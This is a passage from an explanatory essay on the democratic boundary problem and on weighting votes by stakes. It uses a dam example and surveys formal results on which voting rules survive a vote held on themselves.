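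Dahl complained in 1970 that almost all the great political philosophers had neglected this question. In 1983 another Whelan, the political theorist Frederick Whelan, named it the "boundary problem" and used it to argue against the all-affected principle. Arrhenius quotes his argument at length. Before the people affected by an issue can vote on it, someone has to decide who they are, and that decision will largely settle the issue. Presumably that decision should be democratic too. If so, the people affected by it should make it, and someone has to decide who those people are. Frederick Whelan concluded that this was "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible".

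One of his examples was Northern Ireland. In 1998, Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic each held a referendum on the Good Friday Agreement, while the people of Great Britain took part only through their government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either electorate as the product of an illegitimate border. Both could be sincere democrats, but a referendum on who should vote wouldn't have settled the dispute, because they would have disagreed in the same way about who could vote in it. An estimated 96% of Northern Ireland's Catholics and 52% of its Protestants backed the agreement, so the dispute mattered less than it might have.

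### The argument in steps

Before a democracy can take any decision, as the political philosopher Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out, some rule has to specify who takes part. If another democratic body chooses the rule, someone must already have decided who belongs to that body. With voting weights added, the argument goes like this:

1. A decision is democratic only if the right people make it, with the right voting weights.
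2. An earlier decision has to settle who those people are and what weights they have.
3. The earlier decision must be democratic as well.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of votes.

The first three claims together require an endless series of votes, since each vote needs another before it. If all four claims are true, no group of people has ever made a democratic decision.

Anyone who objects to the referendum on nuclear tests by the Mexican border already accepts that the right people have to take part. In practice, something always settles the electorate before the polls open, even if it's only custom. So the argument depends on the claim that this earlier decision must be democratic too. The claim has some appeal, because whoever sets the weights in the valley has in effect decided about the dam. People who think the residents should decide about the dam should therefore care who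 sets the weights.

In the traditional version of the problem, a person is either in the electorate or out of it. Miller warns that letting an excluded minority in may change nothing, because the majority can go on voting as before. The valley is an example. Everyone agrees that the 40 downstream residents should have a vote, but with one vote each they lose. An uncontroversial list of all 100 people affected would solve the traditional problem, but it wouldn't settle how much each person's vote should count, which decides whether the dam is built.

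The traditional question of who gets a vote is a special case of the question about weights, since giving someone a weight of zero excludes her. But solutions to the special case don't always solve the general one. For example, the people of a remote island might easily agree that all of them should vote and nobody else should, but still disagree bitterly about whose losses are bigger.

### Facts and moral theory instead of a vote

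Arrhenius denies that the earlier decision has to be democratic. He says Frederick Whelan begged the question by assuming that it does. Whom a decision affects, and how much, depends on what the options would do to people and on which effects matter. We learn the first by studying the consequences and the second by working out the right theory of the currency. He calls this an epistemic question, which we answer by weighing the evidence for and against different answers, and voting for an answer doesn't make it correct. Utilitarians, he says by comparison, believe that we should maximise well-being, but none of them has made the absurd suggestion that we should also settle what well-being is by asking which definition would maximise it.

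*The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) recounts an old dispute that supports Arrhenius here. The economist Schumpeter thought that each people must define itself, so that a society could exclude people by religion, sex or race and still be a democracy. Dahl replied that on this view Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. He also thought it undeniable that the American South had been undemocratic towards the Black people it excluded. If white Southerners had held a fair referendum among themselves and voted for the exclusion, this would hardly have made it more democratic. If so, some answers to the question of who should vote are wrong whatever any electorate thinks, and the same should go for answers about weights. A 60 to 40 vote by the upstream residents couldn't make a downstream loss count for nothing.

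Song concludes that democracy consists of values as well as procedures, and that we can consult the values when the procedures can't settle a question. She takes the main value to be political equality, and argues from it that existing states should be the units of democracy. Arrhenius also consults democratic values but reaches nearly the opposite view, so agreeing to consult them doesn't produce agreement about what they imply.

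Arrhenius also distinguishes democracy as an ideal from democracy as a practical method for making decisions. A utilitarian can believe that only welfare matters and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because their calculations would probably go wrong. He thinks the all-affected principle can likewise be a good standard for judging institutions even if nobody could follow it from day to day. Frederick Whelan objected that the principle would need a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius grants this but thinks it counts only against using the principle as an everyday method. A standard can also apply to clear cases without exact measurement, just as some people are clearly tall even though we can't measure anyone's height exactly.

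Arrhenius (2004) himself mentions a drawback of this reply in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. Without knowing what interests people have, nobody can tell whether an institution is sufficiently democratic. If two neighbours in the valley disagree about whether a downstream loss is worth 3 units or 1, they will also disagree about whether the vote on the dam was democratic, even after it's over. With equal votes, both could at least check the count.

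### Voting on how to vote

Another regress troubled Arrhenius more at first. Suppose one voter will decide a close contest whose result matters to her neighbour. How she votes affects him, so it seems he should have a say in it, perhaps through a vote on how she must vote. But that vote would also affect people, so perhaps there should be another vote on how its voters must vote.

His first answer is that people have a fundamental interest in controlling their own votes, so each person alone should decide how she votes. He treats an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick similarly. Four men propose to the same woman, and her decision greatly affects all of them, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius says that her interest is vital enough to give her a veto, while the suitors may try to persuade her with flowers and poems. This gets the case right,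 but a little too easily, because a theorist who can give each kind of interest whatever power seems appropriate will never meet a counterexample. Arrhenius concedes that he would need a worked-out theory of the currency to show that his answer isn't ad hoc.

Arrhenius's other answer, which doesn't rely on exempting anything, is that there is no real regress, because each new level of voting only reproduces the original choice. Suppose three people must choose between two options. Under A, the first two people get 1 unit each and the third gets nothing. Under B, the third gets 1 unit and the other two get nothing. Everyone has 1 unit at stake, so everyone should have the same influence, and one vote each will do. The second person votes for A and the third for B, which leaves the first to decide. Now suppose all three vote on how the first person must vote. Their choice settles whether the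 outcome is A or B, so each person has exactly as much at stake as before and should have exactly as much influence. A vote on how to hold this vote would have the same stakes again.

The argument works for weights too. Suppose the residents of the valley must choose a scale that counts downstream losses either in full or at one third. The dam is defeated if the losses count in full and passes if they count at one third. Choosing the scale therefore decides whether the dam is built, so each upstream resident has 1 unit at stake in that choice and each downstream resident has 3. Votes in proportion to these stakes favour counting the losses in full, by 120 to 60. A vote on how to weight that vote would have the same result, and so would a vote on how to weight the second one.

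This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every level raises a new problem. But the residents never agreed on the figure 3. If d is a downstream resident's true loss, measured in units of the upstream gain, the dam should lose when d is more than 1.5. Counting the losses in full should win the vote on the scale under the same condition, and so on for every level above it. The question therefore has the same answer at every level, and finding it requires knowing d. An upstream resident who sincerely believes that d is 1 will say that the stakes in choosing the scale are equal, that everyone should have one vote on it, and that counting losses at one third therefore wins 60 to 40. Going up a level gives neither side a new reason to change its mind. Formal voting theory is the place to ask what happens when each proposed set of weights is used to vote on itself.

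The stakes in the earlier vote also match those in the later one exactly only when the earlier vote settles the later one and does nothing else. Suppose the same scale will also apply to a vote on a new road, which would benefit each downstream resident by 2 units and harm each upstream resident by 1. With gains and losses counted in full, the road wins 80 to 60. If downstream stakes count for a third, it loses by 60 to about 27. Choosing the full scale therefore means having the road and no dam, so each downstream resident has 5 units at stake in the choice of scale and each upstream resident has 2. That ratio is 2.5, compared with 3 for the dam and 2 for the road. To weight a vote on a permanent scale, an assessor would have to predict every decision that the valley will ever use it for.

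People may also care about the scale itself. A downstream resident might share Robbins's fury at being ranked against a neighbour, and object to counting for a third even in a vote she was bound to win. If this insult is a real loss, her stake in choosing the scale is bigger than her stake in the dam. This extra stake seems unlikely to reverse many results, but it means that even the ratio of stakes can change between levels.

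### Being right and having authority

Voting weights raise two separate issues. One is what makes a set of weights correct, and the other is what entitles someone to impose them on people who reject them. A woman may know that her neighbour needs an operation, for example, without being entitled to have him operated on. Arrhenius addresses the first issue by arguing that facts about people's interests, together with the right moral theory, determine the correct weights. But Frederick Whelan asked how the earlier decision was to be *made*, which sounds more like the second issue, and a theory of correctness doesn't settle it.

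In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) think that much of the literature on the boundary problem confuses different problems. In the procedural version, a decision is democratic only if people democratically adopted the rules for making it, the rules for adopting those rules, and so on without end. In the conceptual version, a decision is democratic only if the concept of democracy determines who should take part. In the value-focused version, whatever makes democracy worth having must determine this instead.

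Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson reject the procedural requirement. They argue that standard definitions of democracy don't contain it, and that nobody applies a similar requirement to other forms of rule. A king's decrees are royal decrees even if the people once voted to have a king. They also argue that if we ought to decide at least some things democratically, it must be possible to do so, but every existing constitution goes back to some undemocratic decision. They acknowledge that this last argument won't persuade a determined sceptic who doubts that democratic decisions are possible, but they reply that many people who press the procedural problem aren't such sceptics and do think we should decide things democratically.

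They also give the example of a monarch who, about to resign, decrees that everyone shall have a fair and equal opportunity to argue about an issue and vote on it. The people do so and reach a unanimous decision. The decision seems democratic, even though they never voted on the decree and would have voted it down if they had. The example is convincing on this point, but because the vote was unanimous, the result would have been the same under any weights. Suppose the monarch's last decree had instead set the weights for the dam. She might have given each downstream resident 3 votes, or 1, or a tenth of a vote. Someone who rejects the procedural requirement can't object to any of these weights on the ground that nobody voted on them. To say that one decree was better than another, we have to return to the question of what the correct weights are.

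Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson don't think the concept of democracy settles who should decide. They point out that Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour unequal power without seeming to misunderstand the word "democracy". So they turn to the values behind democracy. If democracy is valuable because it gives people influence over what affects them, then the people affected should take part. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that its value lies in people relating to each other as equals, which suggests that people who live together should decide together. If its value lies in regularly replacing the governing elite, the electorate should be whichever one does this best.

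They are right that each of these values has implications for who should vote, which is all they need to show that the problem has a solution. But in the valley, the solutions differ. The first value is the main argument for giving downstream residents 3 votes each, the second seems to support one vote each, and the third has no obvious connection with anyone's stake in a dam. A philosopher can leave the choice between them open, but the residents need one set of weights before they can vote.

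Arrhenius has a partial answer to the question of authority. He rejects the idea that people may introduce a principle only by a democratic decision, because then nobody could justifiably introduce democracy in a country without it. He would choose whichever practical arrangement comes closest to the ideal. This suggests letting the assessor who is most likely to get the weights right set them, which may be enough where people agree on who is reliable. But suppose the upstream residents trust an economist who would count dollars, and the downstream residents trust a fisheries officer who would count meals. Each side thinks its own candidate is more reliable, largely because it expects the candidate to produce the figure it already believes. To choose an assessor by reliability, they would first have to agree on the question they wanted the assessor to answer.

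Another way to stop the regress is to deny that a stake in a decision gives anyone a right to help make it. Miller's example is a job appointment. The candidates may have far more at stake than anyone on the selection committee, but we don't invite them to join it. He thinks they can demand fair consideration of their interests, which is different from a vote. Valentini later argues more broadly in *Who Should Decide* that no general democratic principle determines who should make decisions. In her view, facts such as whom a decision affects often matter instead to how people should make it.

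If these arguments succeed, they count against weighting votes by stakes at all, since an impartial committee could consider the stakes and decide about the dam itself. But someone who wants weighted votes on the dam can still use part of them. Working out the weights is more like judging candidates than like sharing out power, and the people with the most to gain from a particular answer are badly placed to judge. So it would be consistent to give the downstream residents 3 votes each on the dam but no vote on what their weight should be. The League of Nations did something similar in 1920 and 1921, when the Swedish inhabitants of the Åland Islands wanted to leave Finland. As Anthony Whelan describes, the League had two outside commissions investigate, then sided with Finland on who counted as the people while recommending considerable autonomy for the islanders. Courts have ended disputes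 about voting weights similarly. An outside body can end a dispute, but the losers can still ask why they should accept its judgment.

### Would it help to ask everyone?

The regress may never reach a point where everybody has a vote and there is nobody left to add, because nothing guarantees that the electorate will grow from one level to the next. Arrhenius explains this in a note, for which he credits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The dam affects 100 people, and if the only dispute is over who votes on it, the choice of electorate affects the same 100. By Arrhenius's own argument about repeated stakes, the series could go on for ever without reaching anyone outside the valley.

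He suggests another way of involving everyone. Since reasonable people will disagree about what counts as being affected, they could vote on a general definition once and use it for every later decision. Intuitively, he thinks, everyone should take part in that vote. It would have one clear advantage over a vote in the valley, because most voters wouldn't know which side of a future dam they would be on and so couldn't easily tailor the definition to suit themselves.

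It's much less clear that the suggestion would work for weights. "Everyone" settles who takes part, but the residents would still need to know how much each person's vote counts. If votes should be in proportion to stakes, someone must measure the stakes that billions of people have in the definition of a stake. If everyone gets one vote, the whole scheme rests on an equal vote on a question in which people's stakes differ enormously. A general definition would also leave a lot undecided. People might agree that homes and livelihoods count and that disgust at a neighbour's reading doesn't, but someone would still have to decide how much the flooded shrine counts.

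Arrhenius accepts that nobody could hold such a vote. He offers it as an ideal to approximate, like the hypothetical agreements that Hobbes, Kant and Rawls used to justify political arrangements. But someone has to work out how the hypothetical vote would have gone, and whoever does this for the valley is an assessor who relies on a particular theory of what she is measuring.

### Stakes as differences between options

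Miller raised a separate objection in 2009, which Arrhenius quotes. Suppose that a decision affects you if it leaves you better or worse off than you were before. One group is choosing between a policy that would harm a second group and a policy that would leave the second group as it is. To know whether the second group should have votes, we must know which policy will win, and that may depend on who has votes.

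The dam case is worse than circular, because no assignment of votes is stable. If the downstream residents have 3 votes each, they defeat the dam and the river doesn't change. By this test the decision didn't affect them, so they should have had no votes. But if they have no votes, the dam passes 60 to 0 and each of them loses 3 units, so they should have had votes.

Arrhenius replies that a stake is a difference between the options, not a change from how things were before. In his version of Miller's case, the first policy gives one group 10 units and the other −10, while the second gives them 5 and 0. The second group has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, and the first has 5. The downstream residents likewise have 3 units at stake whether the dam passes or fails, so the assessor can fix their weights before anyone votes, which removes the circle.

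Miller had expected this reply. He argued that if everyone whom a decision might possibly affect gets a vote, the electorate grows with every possibility raised in the discussion beforehand, and only an electorate of the whole human race is sure to include everyone. Arrhenius says that this ignores an alternative, and that we should include only the people whose interests are at stake in the choice a group is actually making, rather than in some other choice. This keeps the electorate small, but the assessor can't begin until somebody has decided what the options are.

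### Whoever sets the options sets the stakes

Suppose the regional government decides that there will be a dam and asks the valley only where to put it. Both sites would flood the downstream land equally. A downstream resident loses 3 units either way, so the options don't differ in value for her, and she has no stake and gets no votes. The upstream residents, who would have slightly cheaper electricity with one site than with the other, decide alone. In Arrhenius's terms, the 40 people who lose most from the dam would have had interests at stake in a different choice.

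The options can also shrink a stake without removing it. Suppose the government offers the valley a choice between the dam and a factory. The factory would do nothing for the upstream residents and would pollute the downstream residents' water, a loss of 2.5 units for each of them.

| Options on the ballot | Each upstream stake | Each downstream stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam, or the river as it is | 1 | 3 | The river wins, 120 to 60 |
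| The dam, or the factory | 1 | 0.5 | The dam wins, 60 to 20 |
| The dam at a better or a worse site for upstream residents | 0.2 | 0 | The better site wins, 12 to 0 |

The assessor makes no mistake in any row of the table. In each vote the better of the two options wins, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem implies. Compared with the river as it is, the dam is worse by 60 units in total and the factory by 100, so the voters are right to prefer the dam to the factory. The valley would have been better off with neither, but the theorem applies only to the options on the ballot.

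Governments often have honest reasons for offering a narrow choice. Miller notes that Oxford City Council can make decisions about rubbish collection but not about health services, and this isn't obviously undemocratic. He calls the range of issues that a body may decide its scope, and complains that most writers on the boundary problem neglect it. Big projects typically require decisions from several bodies with different scopes, and people's stakes change from one decision to the next. Suppose a parliament first votes on whether to build a dam in one of 20 equally likely valleys. If stakes shrink with probability, as Arrhenius suggests, each downstream resident has a stake of 3 divided by 20, or 0.15. When the ministry chooses between the valleys, her stake is 3. When the regional government chooses the exact site, it is 0. If the ministry chooses her valley without a vote, she never has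 more than 0.15 of a vote on a project that will leave her 3 units worse off.

The plebiscites after the First World War had a similar limit. Anthony Whelan notes that only the defeated states' territory was under consideration, so self-determination for the Allies' own colonies, or for Ireland, never came up. Officials may have counted the votes in Schleswig carefully, but the victors had already chosen which peoples could vote.

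Arrhenius says that a full account of influence would have to include a person's control over which alternatives people get to vote on. So he could say that the downstream residents should have had a large say in whether to put "no dam" on the ballot. We can work out how large from his argument about repeated stakes. If the option is on the ballot, the river stays as it is, and if it's left off, the valley gets a dam, so the stakes in setting the ballot are again 1 and 3.

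This seems to be the right thing for him to say, but a vote on what to put on the ballot also needs a set of options. If the government offers the residents a choice between two lists and both contain only dams, the downstream residents have no stake in that choice either. The principle gives them votes only if someone has already thought of leaving the river alone and has the authority to propose it.

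## What happens when weighted voters vote on their own weights?

A group that wants to change its voting weights can vote on the change using its current weights. This avoids an endless series of earlier votes to set the weights for each later one. Economists call a voting rule self-stable or self-maintaining if no alternative can defeat it in a vote held under that rule. Unless people restrict which rules they may propose, very few rules are self-stable, and most of those give power to very few people.

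### Voting on a rule before knowing the issues

If the dam is the only issue the valley will ever vote on, the valley will keep whichever rule it starts with, equal votes or weighted votes, because the side that rule favours can outvote the other. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000) shows something similar for all rules that count everyone's vote equally. Once people know the issue and which side they are on, the side that would win under the present rule can also block any change of rule that would make it lose.

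So self-maintenance can't tell the valley which weights are right for the dam. It becomes more informative when people choose a rule for many future issues that they can't yet foresee. The usual model, which builds on work by the political scientist Douglas Rae in 1969, goes like this:

1. Every future issue is a proposal that passes or fails. Voters don't yet know which proposals they will support, but they have beliefs about how likely each pattern of support is.
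2. A voter judges a rule by her chance of getting her way, which is the probability that the result matches her own preference.
3. Someone suggests replacing the present rule with another.
4. Each voter supports whichever of the two rules gives her the better chance of getting her way.
5. The present rule counts these votes.

### Five voters under majority rule

Suppose five people decide everything by majority, and each is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, whatever the others think. A voter gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her. The other four can agree or disagree with her in 16 equally likely ways, and at least two agree in 11 of them, so her chance of getting her way is 11/16.

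Now someone proposes that only voters 1, 2 and 3 should keep their votes. Each of them would get her way unless both of the others disagreed with her, so her chance would rise to 3/4. Voters 4 and 5 would get their way half the time, by luck. Three voters gain and two lose, so the change passes under majority rule.

| Rule | Chance for each person with a vote | Chance for each person without one |
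|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 11/16 | – |
| Four of the five must agree to a proposal | 10/16 | – |
| All five must agree | 17/32 | – |
| Majority of three | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Two people, who must both agree | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| One dictator | 1 | 1/2 |

Weights proportional to stakes are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose the valley faces a long series of issues, each resident is equally likely to be for or against each one, and downstream residents have three votes each on every issue. A downstream resident then gets her way about 56% of the time and an upstream resident about 52%. Any 31 downstream residents hold 93 of the 180 votes, which is enough to restrict voting to themselves. Each of them would then get her way about 57% of the time. They would shut out all 60 upstream residents and nine downstream residents with as much at stake as they have. Shutting out only the upstream residents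 would help them less.

### Rules that count everyone equally

Barbera and Jackson avoid this problem by considering only rules under which every vote counts equally and a proposal passes if at least a fixed number of people support it. Among these, majority rule is the only self-stable rule if everyone has the same probability of wanting change and the number of voters is odd.

This is true even if each person has only a 1% chance of wanting any given change. Such a cautious group still would not prefer a high threshold. If a voter imagines a particular split without knowing which side she will be on, she is more likely to be in the larger group, so she wants the larger group to win. In the five-voter example, raising the threshold from three votes to four would cut each voter's chance of getting the result she wants from 11/16 to 10/16.

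Majority rule is safe in this setting because nobody may propose a rule that treats people unequally. That restriction seems reasonable for a parliament, but someone has to impose it and keep it in force. Defenders of stakes-weighted voting can't adopt the restriction, because they want some people to have more votes than others.

Even giving each person one vote doesn't guarantee a stable voting rule when people differ in how likely they are to want change. Barbera and Jackson describe ten voters, of whom four have a 1% chance of supporting any change and six have a 99% chance. The six can use majority rule to lower the threshold from six votes to four, but then the other four have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

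In another example, three voters each have a 50% chance of wanting change, one has a 37.5% chance and one has a chance of about 19%. No threshold is self-stable for this group. If proposals need two votes, the two most cautious voters raise the threshold to three. If proposals need three votes, the other three voters lower it to two, so the group could alternate between the two thresholds forever.

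The economist Koray had published a bleaker result in 2000. He asked which rules for choosing among three or more options would choose themselves whatever people's preferences were, if people ranked voting rules by the results they expected from them. He also required a rule to respect unanimous preferences and to treat all options alike. Using Arrow's impossibility theorem, he showed that only dictatorship meets all these requirements. Barbera and Jackson require only that a rule not lose to a rival, and they allow it to favour the status quo.

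### When only a dictatorship maintains itself

Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, extended Barbera and Jackson's question to voters with different weights, and found that only a few rules of a very particular form are self-stable. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, went further and proved that under certain assumptions only a dictatorship maintains itself. He makes these assumptions:

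- The present rule and its rivals can be any "simple games". These are rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal, unanimous support passes it, and unanimous opposition defeats it.
- Everyone believes that each voter is equally likely to support or oppose each proposal, independently of the others.
- A rule counts as self-maintaining only if it survives however indifferent voters vote.
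- The same rule decides ordinary issues and changes to the rule, and voters look only one change ahead.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about how indifferent voters vote. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 have taken over and now decide by majority. Someone suggests that a proposal should also pass if its supporters are exactly 1, 4 and 5, or exactly 2, 4 and 5. Voter 1 would gain in the first case and lose in the second, and both are equally likely, so she is indifferent. Voter 2 is indifferent for the same reason. If both vote for the change anyway, it passes by two votes to one. A dictator, by contrast, always gets her way. Any other rule would sometimes deny her that, so she is never indifferent and never gives up her position.

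In this example the change gives more power to voters 4 and 5, so not every change brings a group closer to a dictatorship. Gafni's theorem means only that a group can't be sure of stopping anywhere else.

The new rule is also rather strange, because voters 1, 4 and 5 could pass a proposal and voters 2 and 3 could pass the opposite one. No set of weights with a majority threshold allows this. Gafni shows that if only weighted majority rules may compete, at least one other rule survives under the same beliefs. With five voters, this rule gives one person five votes and the others one each, and a proposal needs more than five votes to pass. It is only slightly less lopsided than a dictatorship, since the big voter gets her way 31/32 of the time and each small voter 17/32. The big voter would prefer to be a dictator, but she needs one more vote to make that change, and the small voters won't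 help because their own chances would fall to 1/2.

### When two voters are enough

Gafni gets a larger class of rules by changing two assumptions. Indifferent voters now stick with the present rule, but the rule has to survive whatever beliefs the voters might share about future issues. Among simple games, and also among weighted majority rules, the rules that survive are exactly those whose minimal winning coalitions have at most two members. A minimal winning coalition is a group that can pass a proposal but couldn't if any member left. Only three kinds of rule qualify: a dictatorship, majority rule among three people, and a rule under which one person has a veto and needs one partner from a given list.

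Suppose two people can pass any proposal together, and nobody else can pass one without them. Such pairs are stable because no other rule would be better for both people. When they agree, they already get their way. When they disagree, exactly one of them gets her way under any rule. So a new rule can help one of them only by hurting the other, who will then refuse to vote for it.

Three voters can all expect to gain from changing the rule if they hold certain beliefs about future proposals. Suppose everyone in the group of five expects only three kinds of proposal, all equally likely: those supported by voters 1 and 2 alone, by 1 and 3 alone, and by 2 and 3 alone. Under majority rule all of these fail, so each of the three voters gets her way a third of the time. The three have enough votes to change the rule so that they decide by majority among themselves. All the proposals would then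 pass, and each of the three would get her way two-thirds of the time.

Requiring a rule to survive every possible belief is very demanding, but Gafni shows that every weighted majority rule maintains itself under at least one. In the dam case, for example, people expect only a single issue, so they have no reason to want a different rule unless they are going to lose.

Gafni says that Azrieli and Kim found the same class of rules with pairs, although they assumed independent preferences and allowed any rival, even a lottery. This agreement makes the result look less like an accident of one model. But both models assume that people care only about getting their way.

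Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Minimal Stable Voting Rules*, assumes instead that people want as much power as possible, because they may have no idea what issues will come up. He makes four assumptions about these preferences:

- No rule is better for some people without being worse for others.
- People's names don't matter.
- A person without power doesn't care which rule leaves her powerless.
- Everyone prefers some power to none.

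A voting rule is unstable if some minimal winning coalition can find another rule that is better for at least one of the coalition's members and worse for none of them. Hermida-Rivera proves that every stable rule gives at least one voter a veto. Any rule under which a fixed group must agree unanimously is stable, whether the group is one person or everybody.

Different rules last in Hermida-Rivera's model than in Gafni's. Majority rule among three voters survives in Gafni's model when indifferent voters favour the present rule, because no two of the three can both raise their chances of getting their way above 3/4. It falls in Hermida-Rivera's model, because two of them can each raise their share of the power from a third to a half by shutting out the other member. Requiring all five voters to agree survives in Hermida-Rivera's model, because everyone has an equal share of power and they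 can't all increase it. But people who only want to get their way would unanimously replace it with majority rule, raising their chances from 17/32 to 11/16. Which rules last therefore depends on what people want from a rule, and the theorems don't establish what that is.

There is some evidence of concentrated power where people can change the rules by ordinary vote. Gafni had in mind blockchain organisations, whose members vote with tokens they can buy and sell. He cites work by Falk and colleagues on four large ones, in which the three or four biggest token holders could together decide almost every vote. This fits his theory but is only a weak test of it, because people can also gain control by buying tokens.

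### Adding unequal stakes

These models count every win as equally valuable, but giving some voters larger stakes need not change how anyone votes. If voter 4 always has three times as much at stake as the others, all her gains and losses triple, so she prefers the same rules and votes the same way. The takeover by voters 1, 2 and 3 still passes. Barbera and Jackson point out an exception. A person may care more about winning when she wants change than when she wants to keep things as they are, and this can remove stable rules that would otherwise exist.

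Unequal stakes matter much more if they affect the weights in the vote on the rule. In the takeover, each of the three insiders gains 1/16 and each of the two outsiders loses 3/16. Each outsider has three times as much at stake as each insider, the same ratio as in the dam case. If this vote were weighted by stakes, the takeover would fail by 6 to 3. Majority rule loses in the example because it gives everyone an equal vote even though their stakes are very unequal.

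More generally, suppose an assessor sets accurate new weights for every vote, including votes on the rule. By Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, the rule that would produce more total welfare always wins. Stakes-weighted voting picks the better option every time, so no other rule would produce more, and voters would keep it. Gafni's theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only rules that depend on who supports a proposal and not on how it would affect them.

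This seems to be the best answer a defender of the proportionality principle can give to the formal results, but it depends entirely on the assessor. An assessor who measured the stakes wrongly would be just as secure in her position, because her own figures would set the weights in the vote on whether to keep her.

A group that can't reassess stakes for every vote might use fixed weights based on people's average stakes. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Kim and Azrieli, 2014) supports this for votes between two options, with independent preferences and no payments between voters. Among rules that give nobody a reason to misreport her preference, the one with the highest total welfare gives each person a weight equal to her expected gain from winning. Azrieli and Kim's later result implies that weights of this kind usually wouldn't be upheld in a vote that uses them, so some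 coalition will often have the votes and the motive to change them.

### Voters who care about others or look ahead

The takeover also depends on the insiders caring little about the people they exclude. Suppose each voter values every other person's chance of getting her way at some fraction of her own. An insider and her two allies gain 1/16 each, and the two outsiders lose 3/16 each. The insider will vote against the takeover if the fraction is more than a quarter. Many people would probably value their neighbours' chances that highly, though perhaps not those of strangers or political opponents.

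Gafni extends the model to voters who also want their group to make good decisions. Part of a voter's benefit comes from sharing out resources among those in power, and the rest comes from the group judging correctly. No group of more than two can keep power if only the resources matter, but nearly everyone ends up with a vote when voters care only about good judgment, because larger groups make fewer mistakes.

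In between, a group may settle at different sizes depending on where it starts. When each person judges correctly 60% of the time and resources make up 60% of the benefit, a committee of 217 is stable, but so are a dictatorship and a small oligarchy. When resources make up 90%, the large committee is no longer stable. Better individual judgment also makes the stable committee smaller, because fewer people are needed to get most decisions right. Gafni suggests that AI that helps voters decide could therefore lead to a smaller elite.

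Voters who look ahead have another reason for restraint, since someone who helps to exclude others today may be excluded next. Gafni calculated the effects for groups of three, four and five voters with equally likely preferences. With five voters, there are 1,683 weighted majority rules. If indifferent voters favour the present rule, 80 of these survive when voters look one step ahead, and another 86 survive when they look further.

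One of the additional rules gives two votes to one voter and one vote to each of the other four, and a proposal needs four of the six votes to pass. The four one-vote voters could shut out the voter with two, which would raise each of their chances of getting the outcome they want from 5/8 to 11/16. But three of them could then shut out the fourth, whose chance would fall to 1/2. If the four foresee this, they have a reason to keep the original rule.

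Majority rule among five is unstable even when voters look ahead. The three insiders can move straight to majority rule among three, where no two of them can both do better by moving again, so the prospect of a later change doesn't deter them. The rule with one double vote is equally stable whether that vote belongs to the person with the most at stake or the person with the least.

### A stricter rule for changing the rule

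Most societies make it harder to change the voting rule than to pass an ordinary law, and the International Monetary Fund does the same for changes to its members' shares. Azrieli and Kim think the instability of weighted majority rules may help explain why. In California, by contrast, school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Barbera and Jackson recount that in 2000 voters lowered it to 55% in a ballot that passed with only 53.4%.

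In the five-voter example, requiring all five votes to change the rule prevents the takeover, because voters 4 and 5 will block it. Requiring four votes would also be enough, but only barely. If four voters excluded the fifth and required three votes to pass a proposal, each would get their way 11/16 of the time, the same as before, so they would have no reason to exclude the fifth.

Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary issues, with unanimity for amendments, is self-stable for any group in their model. If amendments need only a two-thirds vote, majority rule is sometimes not self-stable. In their example, 11 of 16 voters nearly always want change and the other 5 hardly ever do. The 11 would like a lower threshold than a majority, and they make up more than two-thirds of the group, so they have enough votes to adopt one.

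Gafni extends the result about unanimity to weighted voting. If a weighted majority rule can never produce a tie, requiring unanimity to change it makes it self-maintaining, whatever people believe about future issues. This would protect weights that are proportional to stakes, but it would protect equal weights or a dictatorship just as well. If the valley's residents started with one vote each and required unanimity for amendments, any single upstream resident could stop the downstream residents from ever getting more votes. Who set the original weights therefore matters more when the amendment rule is stricter.

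The amendment rule may also need protection. Hermida-Rivera points out that most constitutions let people use the amendment procedure to change that procedure, so a coalition that can't change the ordinary rule directly could loosen the amendment rule first. In his model, majority rule for ordinary decisions combined with a two-thirds rule for amendments is unstable for this kind of reason. Gafni adds that whoever controls ordinary decisions can often control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and may be able to make the amendment rule ineffective in practice.

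Sometimes people ignore the existing rule. Gafni mentions the Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, as an example of a group giving up unanimity. But the Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, while the Constitution that replaced them took effect after only nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. The states didn't use the old rule to adopt the new one, so the model doesn't really describe what happened. Hermida-Rivera thinks this is common, and that changes to a country's constitutional voting rules usually result from something like a war or an uprising.

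The group must also choose its amendment rule. If the group of five starts with majority rule for everything, the three people planning a takeover will vote against requiring unanimity for amendments. They would have accepted that requirement before anyone knew who would be in the winning three. At that point, a person with an equal chance of being in any position could expect to get her way 65% of the time if a takeover followed, compared with about 69% if majority rule lasted. A group can therefore protect itself if it adopts the requirement before its members know which coalition they will belong to. The valley's residents don't meet this condition because they already know where they live.

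The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962, when they asked about a rule for making constitutions, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Barbera and Jackson say that Buchanan and Tullock avoided the question and concentrated on unanimous consent. Unanimity is attractive because nobody needs to measure stakes when everyone has a veto. But in the valley, the upstream residents would veto three votes for each downstream resident, and the downstream residents would veto one vote each. Without agreed weights there would be no vote, and the river would stay as it is, as the downstream residents wanted.

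## Can people set their own stakes?

The valley's residents disagree about what an assessor should write down, but each knows things about her own life that an assessor would struggle to find out. Several economists have therefore designed voting schemes in which people show for themselves how much an issue matters to them.

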